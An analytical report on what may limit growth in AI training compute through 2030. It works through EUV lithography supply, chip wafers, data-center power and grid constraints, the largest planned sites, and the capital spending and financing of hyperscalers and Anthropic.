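Every advanced fab depends on EUV lithography machines, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them. In each machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin, which give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and extremely precise mirrors direct that light onto the wafer. A machine costs $300 million to $400 million. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, but not to produce them in large numbers.

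ASML can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It plans to add 30% in 2027 and is studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring output to about 85 and then 110. In September, JPMorgan analysts who had met ASML's finance chief reported that the company was looking for ways to exceed 110. According to Sterling's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*, the limit was how fast ASML could assemble the machines, not its supply of parts. ASML said in October that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). TSMC had said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. Both statements can be true if TSMC, ASML's largest customer, gets its machines and others have to wait.

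In his March 2026 interview, Patel calculated how much AI hardware each machine can support. One gigawatt of data-center capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin systems requires about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. The 3-nanometer wafers need 20 EUV exposures each, or 1.1 million in total, and the others bring the total to about 2 million. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

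75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt. If a Rubin chip draws about 3.3 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a gigawatt can power 300,000 Rubins. One EUV machine can then support the production of about 86,000 Rubins a year, or about 750,000 H100e, along with their memory, CPUs and switches. A machine that worked only on 3-nanometer wafers could handle about 30,000 wafers a year.

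His wafer figure may be too high. At 60 dies per wafer, 55,000 wafers hold 3.3 million dies of the largest size, while 300,000 Rubins need only 600,000 processor dies. CPUs, switches and defective dies account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Each machine may therefore support more chips than he calculates.

Fabs already had 250 to 300 EUV machines by Patel's count. He expected ASML's output to pass 100 a year only around 2030, bringing the total to about 700, enough to make 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if the machines made nothing else. ASML's current plans would reach that output two years earlier. The total would then be about 750 by the end of 2030 if output stayed at 110 a year, or about 860 if it kept growing 30% a year. Either way, the total would grow 1.2x to 1.3x a year. Newer machines are also faster, which Patel leaves out for simplicity, but JPMorgan's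 analysts note that each chip is using more EUV.

Patel concludes that chip production will limit AI compute more than power will, and that the specific limit will be lithography by 2028 or 2029. He reasons that a data center can be built in less than a year, while fabs and their equipment take far longer. TSMC's management expressed a similar view in January 2026, according to StatementDog's summary in *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. They said TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck because the large cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years ahead.

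The lithography numbers alone do not support this conclusion. A limit of 200 gigawatts a year is almost seven times the 30 gigawatts that Epoch projected in 2024 for all US AI data centers in 2030. Even a third of the world's EUV machines could supply more than 60 gigawatts of chips a year. Patel predicts a shortage by comparing production with AI companies' ambitions, such as OpenAI's wish for 52 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade. Lithography would be the limit only if companies could pay for and power data centers on that scale. There is a better case for fabs as a nearer limit, since making chips also requires a factory and many other machines.

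New competitors would add fabs, but they would also have to buy EUV machines from ASML. Elon Musk's planned Terafab, a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX, aims for volume production in the second half of 2028, though Musk admits the schedule is very uncertain. Making AI chips on older production lines would help more, because 7-nanometer chips can be made with an earlier type of lithography machine. Patel thinks this could happen if computing capacity becomes valuable enough, but the chips would use more electricity, and splitting work among more of them would make it slower.

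### More chips and better chips

Under these combined limits, new compute has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in 2023. Much of the 2023 jump probably came from the switch from Nvidia's A100 to the H100, which does about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic. If buyers had switched completely within the year, 6x growth would have required only twice as many chips.

Growth since 2024 splits roughly into 1.6x more chips and 1.6x more computing power per chip each year. This estimate assumes that a typical chip sold in 2024 was equivalent to one H100 and a typical chip in 2026 is a Blackwell, equivalent to 2.5 H100s. The leading AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied show the same split.

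Better chips still use fab capacity. Blackwell combines two processor dies, each about as large as the H200's single die. Each is only about 1.25x faster than the H200's die, so almost all of Blackwell's gain came from using more silicon. Rubin also has two dies but uses a 3-nanometer process. From the H200 to Rubin, computing speed per die grew about 1.8x a year in 8-bit arithmetic and 1.3x a year in 16-bit.

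Wafer data give a figure between those two. By Epoch's estimates, the supply of leading-edge wafers grew about 1.5x in 2025, while the AI designers' share stayed near 11 or 12%. Their wafer use so also grew about 1.5x, leaving a 1.6x increase in computing power per wafer. That is more than Blackwell's specifications can explain. Sales may have shifted away from weaker chips, or the estimates may be off, since Epoch infers the number of wafers from TSMC's revenue by assuming fixed prices.

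### Growth when fabs are the limit

If logic fabs limit the number of AI chips, then

**growth in new compute = growth in leading-edge wafers × growth in AI's share of them × growth in computing power per wafer**

The cases below use growth in EUV machines as a guide to wafer supply. That growth is slower than the 1.5x of 2025, some of which may have come from TSMC filling production lines it had already built. AI's share starts at 12% in 2025.

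| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers, growth per year | 1.2x | 1.25x | 1.3x |
| AI's share of wafers in 2030 | 35% | 55% | 75% |
| AI's share, growth per year | 1.24x | 1.36x | 1.44x |
| Computing power per wafer, growth per year | 1.3x | 1.5x | 1.8x |
| **New compute, growth per year to 2030** | **1.9x** | **2.5x** | **3.4x** |
| New compute, growth per year once AI's share stops rising | 1.6x | 1.9x | 2.3x |

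The middle case matches the recent pace and is slightly faster than the 2.3x a year that memory would allow. To keep up with the wafers, packaging would have to grow about 1.5x, 1.7x or 1.9x a year, depending on the case. All three rates are within Epoch's 2024 range, but 1.9x is close to the top and would bring packaging capacity to more than a million wafers a month by 2030.

The high case is also fairly close to the lithography limit. Patel's conversion implies that AI would occupy about 570 EUV machines in 2030, two-thirds of even the larger projected total. The high case would require other buyers to accept far fewer leading-edge chips than AI companies, and Rubin's 8-bit gains to continue for several more generations.

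Growth of 5x a year would use up the slack much sooner. With computing power per wafer improving 1.5x a year, AI would need 3.3 times as many wafers each year as the year before. If total supply grew 1.25x a year, AI would need every leading-edge wafer in the world a little over two years after 2025.

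## Electric power, grid connections and data-center sites

A data center cannot run more chips than it can power and cool, and a new power plant or grid connection can take longer to arrive than the chips. The power that a training run needs depends on mostly the same quantities as its compute:

**power = training compute / (seconds × utilization × FLOP per second per watt)**

The last term has to cover the whole facility, so an H100 counts as about 1,700 watts, not the 700 it is rated at.

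### From FLOP to gigawatts

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI started its power estimate from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained for 72 days on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, the chips needed 27 megawatts. That run used 4e25 FLOP, so a run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. With the same chips, methods and training time, it would need 135 gigawatts, more than a quarter of average US power generation.

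Epoch expected three changes to reduce this by 2030. Computation per watt would improve 1.28x a year, or about 4x in total. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double it again. Runs would also get 20% longer each year and so last three times as long, which spreads the work over more time:

5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200 times the power, or about 6 GW

Epoch projected that a single training run could get about 8 GW, which would be enough for this run but leave little margin. The calculation is based on a run lasting about seven months. If the run lasted only 100 days, it would need 12 GW.

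The Astra run gives a more recent starting point for estimating power. According to Epoch AI, the computing equipment at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, can draw 824 MW and is equivalent to 1.02 million H100s, or about 810 watts per H100 equivalent (H100e). At that rate, Astra's 250,000 H100e needed about 200 MW, or roughly 250 MW with cooling. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 200 times as large. It would need about 15 times Astra's power, or just under 4 GW, if efficiency improves 1.4x a year for four years, 8-bit arithmetic doubles efficiency again, and the run lasts six months instead of three and a half. If Astra already used 8-bit arithmetic, the larger run would not gain that doubling and would need about 7.5 GW. The 2024 estimate of 6 GW lies between these two figures.

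### How fast power has to grow

The same relationship holds for growth rates. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, uses this rule:

**growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)**

If compute grows 4x a year, efficiency 1.4x and run length 1.26x, power has to grow about 2.3x a year. EPRI measured similar growth, 2.2x a year, for the largest runs from 2018 to 2025. GPT-4 was trained on a cluster that drew 22 MW, while the xAI data center used to train Grok 3 and Grok 4 had a peak capacity of about 150 MW.

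EPRI assumed that compute would keep growing 4.2x a year, with efficiency improving 1.33x to 1.52x and run length growing 1.1x to 1.2x. It sampled many random combinations from these ranges and found that power demand would grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, demand would reach 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Epoch AI notes on its page about the forecast that this range describes demand. The researchers did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power, and they doubted the upper end most.

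Run length cannot grow for much longer. Without it, power has to grow faster:

| Growth in training compute | Efficiency grows 1.33x a year | 1.4x a year | 1.52x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 1.9x | 1.8x | 1.6x |
| 4x | 3.0x | 2.9x | 2.6x |
| 5x | 3.8x | 3.6x | 3.3x |

The efficiency figures come from chip specifications. Computation per watt improved 1.26x a year across 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023, and 1.4x a year among nine widely used AI chips released since 2019. EPRI averaged the two to get 1.33x, which rises to 1.52x when it includes one doubling over five years from 8-bit arithmetic. If a Rubin GPU draws 3.3 kilowatts, the figure used above for lithography, computation per watt has grown about 1.5x a year in 8-bit arithmetic since the H100, but only 1.2x in 16-bit.

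EPRI also warns that the three factors affect each other. When power is scarce, a developer with more efficient chips will probably do more computation with the same power rather than use less power. For a power-limited run, it therefore works better to apply the rule in reverse, multiplying growth in power, efficiency and run length to get growth in compute.

### What limits the supply of power

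Data centers worldwide have about 120 GW of capacity and should gain another 120 GW by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) November 2026 outlook, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The new AI capacity, about 90 GW, is much more than any single training run would need. But it will be split among companies and countries, and most of it will serve users or run experiments.

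The IEA expects AI data centers' electricity use to grow more slowly than the recent trend in AI chips. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that AI-focused data centers will triple their electricity use by 2030, or about 1.25x a year. Their use grew 1.5x in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. EPRI projects that AI capacity in the United States will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030, or about 1.6x a year. The IEA is more cautious partly because it lowered its outlook to allow for bottlenecks in packaging, memory and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

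The main shortage is of equipment and grid connections. In 2023, the United States had about 1,200 GW of generating capacity, so 30 GW for AI would be 2.5% of the total. The same 30 GW would be about 25% of Japan's capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But a gigawatt-scale site draws all its power in one place, where the lines and substations may have little spare capacity.

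Before connecting a data center, the grid operator studies whether the local network can carry the load at the busiest times and what it would have to upgrade. Applications wait in an interconnection queue, and new power plants go through a similar process before they can deliver electricity. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) reports that the IEA found these queues at record lengths, so even where enough plants exist, their power may not reach customers. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, demand from planned data centers would far exceed the peak demand that the grid can now support, though the IEA does not expect all of them to be built.

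Most of the upgrades take longer than the data center itself:

| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Gigawatt data center, from start of construction to 1 GW | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Large transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| New transmission lines in advanced economies | 4 to 8 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's data on large US sites, the transmission figure from a 2025 IEA report, and the others from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's 2026 special report on AI. Transformers change the voltage between the transmission lines and the site, so a finished building may sit idle until one arrives. A utility that orders a gas turbine at the end of 2026 would receive it around the end of 2031, so most of the large turbines that can power training in 2030 are already on order. In 2024, Epoch estimated that developers could arrange a major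 expansion of gas or solar power within three to five years, which means they would have to commit by sometime between 2025 and 2027 to have the power in 2030.

Companies can avoid some of the wait by contracting with an existing power plant, but few plants are large enough. In 2024, only 27 US plants had more than 2.5 GW of capacity, and other customers had already reserved much of their output. When Amazon sought 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs.

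Permits and local opposition can also delay a project. Residents often blame data centers for higher electricity bills, but according to Tom's Hardware, the IEA has not yet found a clear relationship between data-center growth and prices. A data center can lower other customers' bills if it uses spare capacity and pays its share of the costs, but it can raise them if it requires upgrades that all customers pay for. An overall finding may not persuade local opponents, and a local moratorium can stop a project regardless of its effect on prices.

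### The case that power is expensive but obtainable

Critics of this view argue that AI developers can avoid most of these delays by paying more for power, since it costs them much less than chips. Developers can also choose where to build, and they favor states such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory hurdles.

On-site generation lets a data center start before its grid connection is ready. xAI used gas generators at its first Memphis site in 2025 while it waited to draw 300 MW from the grid. Many US developers now plan on-site gas, often with batteries to absorb sharp swings in an AI data center's demand, according to Modern Power Systems. The IEA estimates that on-site gas could supply 15 to 27 GW to data centers worldwide, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That equals 17 to 30% of the AI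 capacity the agency expects by 2030.

According to *The IEA Weighs in*, companies had proposed 70 GW of on-site power but were building only 5.6 GW. Tom's Hardware's account of the November outlook gives about 180 GW planned or under construction in the United States alone, which suggests that such projects are easy to announce. On-site gas power also needs turbines, and orders of turbines for data centers rose 70% in 2025. Blades are scarce even for the jet engines that some companies use instead. The IEA adds that a site without grid power needs spare generators and a reliable gas supply, which raises its costs.

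A data center needs less new power equipment if it can switch to batteries or pause training during the grid's busiest hours. Grids are built for those hours, so many plants and lines have spare capacity the rest of the time. US plants generated an average of 477 GW in 2023, about 40% of their total capacity, though part of the gap reflects wind and solar farms that cannot run on demand. A training run can resume from a saved copy of the model, so pausing for 1% of the year, or 88 hours, loses little more than 1% of its compute. The IEA recommends such flexibility but in 2025 called it underexplored. Developers have a reason to avoid pausing, since chips lose value even while idle, and batteries can cover only short peaks.

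There is a strong case that power will not limit the growth of training compute over the next two years, because companies have already secured power for several gigawatt-scale sites. The case is weaker for 2030, when growth at the recent pace would require many more turbines and transmission lines than companies can obtain through improvised arrangements. AI companies can get equipment ahead of other buyers by paying more, but the factories that make it take years to expand.

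### The largest sites in 2026, 2027 and 2028

Large data centers are visible in satellite images long before they open, so these images are better evidence than company announcements. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company documents. Together, their computing equipment can draw 15.7 GW, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead. The IEA counts 93 AI sites with 17 GW of capacity, up from less than 2 GW two years earlier, and expects them to reach about 50 GW when complete.

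The table gives IT power, which covers computing equipment but not cooling. The 2026 figures come from the latest version of Epoch AI's database. The figures for later years combine Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) with projections from June and September.

| Site | Main users | Date | IT power | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | late 2026 | 0.8 GW | 1.0 million H100e |
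| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | late 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.8 million H100e |
| Colossus 2, Memphis area | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | late 2026 | 1.2 GW | 1.5 million H100e |
| Goodnight | Google | October 2027 | | 2.0 million H100e |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | not known | November 2027 | | 3.5 million H100e |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | January 2028 | 1.6 GW | 3.7 million H100e |
| New Carlisle, expanded | Anthropic | March 2028 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million H100e |
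| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | May 2028 | 2.3 GW | |

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since 2024 (3.3x a year), while the record for electric power has doubled every ten months (2.3x a year). These rates imply that computing power per watt has grown about 1.4x a year, the same as the trend for leading chips. Both trends rest on ten or fewer data points. When Epoch varied its computing estimates to reflect their uncertainty, it got growth rates for computing power from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

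SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) now holds the record for computing power at a single site, with about 1.5 million H100e at Colossus 2. In June, Epoch expected no site to have much more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and expected Cedar Rapids and Hyperion to then bring the record back to its trend. Growth from Colossus 2 today to Hyperion in January 2028 would be about 2.3x a year, slower than the trend, partly because Colossus 2 is larger than Epoch projected in June.

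Electric power may grow even more slowly. The three sites due to set power records in 2028 have about half the capacity that the trend predicts, and a line through all the projected records rises 1.5x a year. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, because the data include only five future sites and their dates could be wrong by six months or more. The data could also be missing projects that started recently. Colossus 2 was projected to reach gigawatt scale in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026), so a site that breaks ground in 2027 could still open in 2028.

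These sites have enough computing power for rapid growth in the largest run. Hyperion's 3.7 million H100e, running for six months at the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, would perform

3,700,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 1.6e7 ≈ 2.4e28 FLOP

If a six-month run using all of Hyperion started in January 2028, it would end that July. By then, training compute growing 4x a year from Astra's 1e27 FLOP would reach 1.3e28 FLOP, and at 5x a year it would reach 1.9e28. If testing and release took two more months, those figures would rise to 1.6e28 and 2.5e28. The run would therefore roughly keep up with growth of 5x a year.

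The result depends heavily on which chips Meta installs. Hyperion's power per H100-equivalent is only about half that of Colossus 2, which suggests chips newer than Blackwell. If Meta fills the site with Rubin chips, it will have about 420,000 of them. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit arithmetic, in which a Rubin is worth almost nine H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic it is worth only four, so a 16-bit training run would reach 1.1e28 FLOP, or growth of 3.3x a year. An 8-bit run at the same utilization would reach 4.7e28 FLOP.

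Meta is also unlikely to devote the whole site to one run, and a run using half the chips would halve each of these figures. The opening date is uncertain too. Epoch expects the first phase in January 2028, while Quartz reports that Meta will complete it by 2030.

The largest training runs of 2027 don't need a new site. OpenAI could train on all of Abilene for six months and reach 6.5e27 FLOP by mid-2027, about twice what is needed to sustain growth of 5x a year from Astra. The 400,000 GPUs that Huang mentioned for OpenAI's next model would be equivalent to 1 million H100s, almost exactly Abilene's current capacity. Colossus 2 could reach 9.4e27 FLOP in the same time, but its owner shares it with other companies.

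### Training across several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power at one site can split a training run across several. Usually, each site has a full copy of the model, processes its own part of every batch of training text, and computes an adjustment to the parameters. Before the next step, the sites must average these adjustments so that all copies stay identical. Every site must wait for the slowest, so a power failure or slower chips at one site delay the others.

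The exchange between sites requires a lot of bandwidth. Suppose each step takes two transfers of 16 bits per parameter, one to combine the adjustments and one to return the average. With 20N / B steps, as in the latency calculation, the run transfers 640 × N² / B bits in total. Since training compute C is 120 × N² at 20 tokens per parameter, a run of T seconds needs a bandwidth of

**5.3 × C / (B × T) bits per second**

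A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens would need a bandwidth of 1.1 petabits (1.1e15 bits) per second. The model would have about 41 trillion parameters and complete a training step every 1.2 seconds. With the same batch size, a run like Astra's would need about a hundredth of that bandwidth.

Epoch AI judged in 2024 that links of 4 to 20 petabits per second between data centers were feasible by 2030, so bandwidth should be easier to obtain than power. Its calculation assumes the links are always busy, so the chips must compute while data is moving. Models that activate only some of their parameters for each token need more bandwidth for the same compute, because the sites must still synchronize all the parameters. Larger batches reduce the bandwidth needed. Sites can also reduce it by running many training steps between synchronizations, but their copies of the model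 then diverge, which can make training less effective.

Distance matters less than bandwidth. Light takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometers through fiber, a small part of a 1.2-second training step. The much more frequent data exchanges within a step must happen within one site, where delays are measured in microseconds.

Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI, and EPRI reports successful synchronization between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. At that distance, sites can have separate grid connections but may still depend on the same utility or regional grid. Combining sites in different regions would avoid that shared dependence but require long fiber links. Epoch AI says training across campuses is uncommon and has been demonstrated only below the largest scale, so a run spread over several gigawatt sites would be new.

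If OpenAI could divide one training run among three of its sites, the run would have about twice as much power as the largest site could supply alone. Fairwater Wisconsin should have 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028 and the New Mexico site 1.75 GW, and Abilene already has 0.8 GW, for a total of about 4.8 GW. The increase is useful, but a doubling spread over four years raises annual growth by a factor of only 1.2. Dividing a run also doesn't relieve a general shortage of turbines or transformers, since the chips need the same total power wherever they are.

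### Growth when power is the limit

The cases below use EPRI's ranges for efficiency and for the power of the largest run, which is 4 to 16 GW at the end of 2030. The low case would take only two existing sites or one site larger than Fairwater Wisconsin, which should have about 2.7 GW in 2028 including cooling. The high case would take several large campuses and power equal to 18% of the AI capacity that the IEA expects the world to add by 2030.

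| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the largest run at the end of 2030 | 4 GW | 16 GW |
| Growth in power per year, from Astra's 0.25 GW | 1.9x | 2.6x |
| Growth in efficiency per year | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| **Growth in training compute per year, from Astra** | **2.5x** | **3.9x** |
| Growth per year once a run fills the largest site | 1.7x | 2.7x |

Growth measured from Astra can be faster because that run used only about a sixth of the power Colossus 2 has now. The last row starts from Colossus 2, at about 1.6 GW including cooling. From there, power has to grow only 1.3x to 1.8x a year to reach the same totals.

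If runs last as long as Astra's, the two cases lead to about 5e28 and 4e29 FLOP by the end of 2030. Six-month runs would raise these to 9e28 and 6e29. Growth of 5x a year would require about 25 GW for a single six-month run, even if efficiency improved 1.5x a year. That is most of the 30 GW OpenAI plans to have for all its work in 2030.

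## Capital: spending ceilings, debt and longer lead times

How much capital AI companies need depends on how fast computing power grows and how fast it gets cheaper:

**growth in spending = growth in new compute / growth in performance per dollar**

Performance per dollar has grown about 1.49x a year. If that continues, spending would have to grow about 2.7x a year for new compute to grow 4x a year, or about 1.7x a year for new compute to grow 2.5x.

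### How fast computing power gets cheaper

Epoch AI calculated the 1.49x figure by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It covers 2023 to 2025 in constant dollars, with a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. In nominal dollars, which companies use for budgeting, the rate is 1.45x. Epoch has also published lower estimates, such as the 1.35x used above for the best length of a training run and the historical average of about 1.3x in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

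Performance per dollar improved unevenly. According to Epoch's quarterly figures, buyers spent about $120 billion on AI chips in 2024, three times as much as in 2023, but each dollar bought only 1.2 times as much performance. In 2025, spending grew 1.6 times, to $196 billion, and performance per dollar grew 1.9 times as most of the money went to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because the trend is fitted to only three years, with one big jump in the middle, it is a weak guide to the next four.

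Compute per dollar may improve more slowly for two reasons. The HBM in a Rubin chip could cost $2,000 to $8,000 more in 2027 than in 2026, and Nvidia will probably pass some of that increase on to buyers. Epoch also counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what they pay to have them made, without Nvidia's large margin, so the average improves as those chips gain share, even if no chip gets better.

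The 1.49x figure covers only chips. Google spends about 35% of its infrastructure budget on data centers rather than servers and networking. But a data center's cost depends mainly on its power capacity, and computation per watt improves about 1.4x a year, so the data center cost per unit of compute falls almost as fast as the chip cost.

Recent history fits the rule well. Capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, has grown about 1.7x a year at the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large fleets of data centers. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives 2.5x, which matches the measured growth in new compute. For single training runs, compute growth of 5x a year implies that costs rise 3.4x a year, close to the 3.5x that Epoch AI measures.

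### The spending each growth rate requires

Epoch suggests about $1 trillion as a starting point for the world's AI capex in 2027. The table extends that figure to 2030 and compares it with world output, assumed to be $130 trillion by then.

| Growth in new compute | Performance per dollar | Growth in spending | Spending in 2030 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 1.49x | 1.7x | $4.7 trillion | 4% |
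| 2.5x | 1.3x | 1.9x | $7.1 trillion | 5% |
| 4x | 1.49x | 2.7x | $19 trillion | 15% |
| 4x | 1.3x | 3.1x | $29 trillion | 22% |
| 5x | 1.49x | 3.4x | $38 trillion | 29% |
| 5x | 1.3x | 3.8x | $57 trillion | 44% |

Total world investment, including housing, roads and factories, is roughly a quarter of world output. If training compute grew 4x a year, AI would take more than half of that investment by 2030, and an even larger share if chips improved only 1.3x a year. Growth of 5x a year would require more than all of the world's investment. Epoch concludes that spending could grow fast enough for 4x only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically.

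Growth of 2.5x a year is much less extreme, but still enormous by current standards. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

These sums can be checked against forecasts of power capacity. Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, $4.7 trillion would pay for 94 GW in a single year, slightly more than the 90 GW of AI capacity that the IEA expects the world to add by 2030. Adding 90 GW would cost $4.5 trillion over about four years, or $1.1 trillion a year, which is consistent with spending that hardly grows after 2027.

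Even if spending stayed flat at $1 trillion, new compute would grow 1.3x to 1.5x a year as chips improved.

### Capex has caught up with cash flow

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined guidance for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase.

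Fitzgerald thinks spending of $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Bank of America estimates $1.16 trillion for the hyperscalers, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. These figures imply spending growth of 1.4x to 1.6x, which would let new compute grow 2.0x to 2.4x, a little below the recent pace. Such forecasts have been much too low before. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

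Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for all this from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Epoch AI found that this cash flow grew 23% a year at the four companies and Oracle, while capex grew 70%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it did so in the second quarter.

The four companies other than Oracle had $62 billion of free cash flow (what remains after capex) in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year before. But in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Epoch's trends implied that it would not turn negative at Google until early 2027, or at Meta until later that year. A single quarter can be misleading, though. Google's $9.1 billion shortfall included a European Commission fine and inventory for chip sales.

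All these companies remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server or building over its useful life. They now need outside money to keep increasing capex, but not yet much. Bank of America expects capex to exceed cash flow by about $163 billion in 2027, or 14% of the total. The five hyperscalers sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. Alphabet, Google's parent, also raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder.

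The gap widens quickly after that. Suppose capex and cash flow are both $1 trillion in 2027, and capex keeps growing 1.7x a year and cash flow 1.23x. In 2030, capex would be $4.9 trillion and cash flow $1.9 trillion, so the companies would have to raise $3 trillion that year, about ten times the rate at which they sold bonds in 2026.

Shareholders are already uneasy about AI spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results and Amazon's fell about 7%, while Microsoft's rose. Weak growth in Google's search business also contributed to Alphabet's fall. Creditors have less reason to worry about the richest companies. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that Moody's sees little doubt about their investment-grade ratings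 for now. Oracle is in a weaker position, since S&P Global has cut its rating to one notch above junk.

### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

AI developers that rent their computing power depend more directly on outside capital. In a November 2, 2026 filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, almost all for computing, equipment leases and data centers. They run until 2045, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists about $161 billion for Broadcom equipment, $121 billion for Google, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX and $110 billion for Amazon. The $895 billion total excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion more that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips, because that deal has no fixed dollar amount.

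The next year looks affordable. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised another $107 billion by selling shares in November (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). Investors bought more stock than the company first planned to sell, at a price above the expected range, even though the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026).

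Anthropic's later payments for computing capacity depend on revenue growth. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware calculated that the company's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October, but the deals would still cost 1.3 times that.

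Revenue can fall much faster than these costs. About 80% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 depended on how much customers used its models, and two customers reportedly supplied a fifth of revenue (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*). Most of the costs are fixed. Anthropic had to pay about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion in computing commitments whether or not it used the capacity, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

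### The case that finance is not the immediate limit

Anthropic announced a $50 billion computing program in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, the program had nearly $50 billion in traceable debt, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from this that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

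The largest piece is a $34.5 billion loan for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks, lend the money to a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists only for this deal) rather than to Anthropic. This company buys the racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to repay the lenders. The lenders release the loan in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it.

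The debt has three layers, called tranches, which differ in interest rate and in who gets paid first.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

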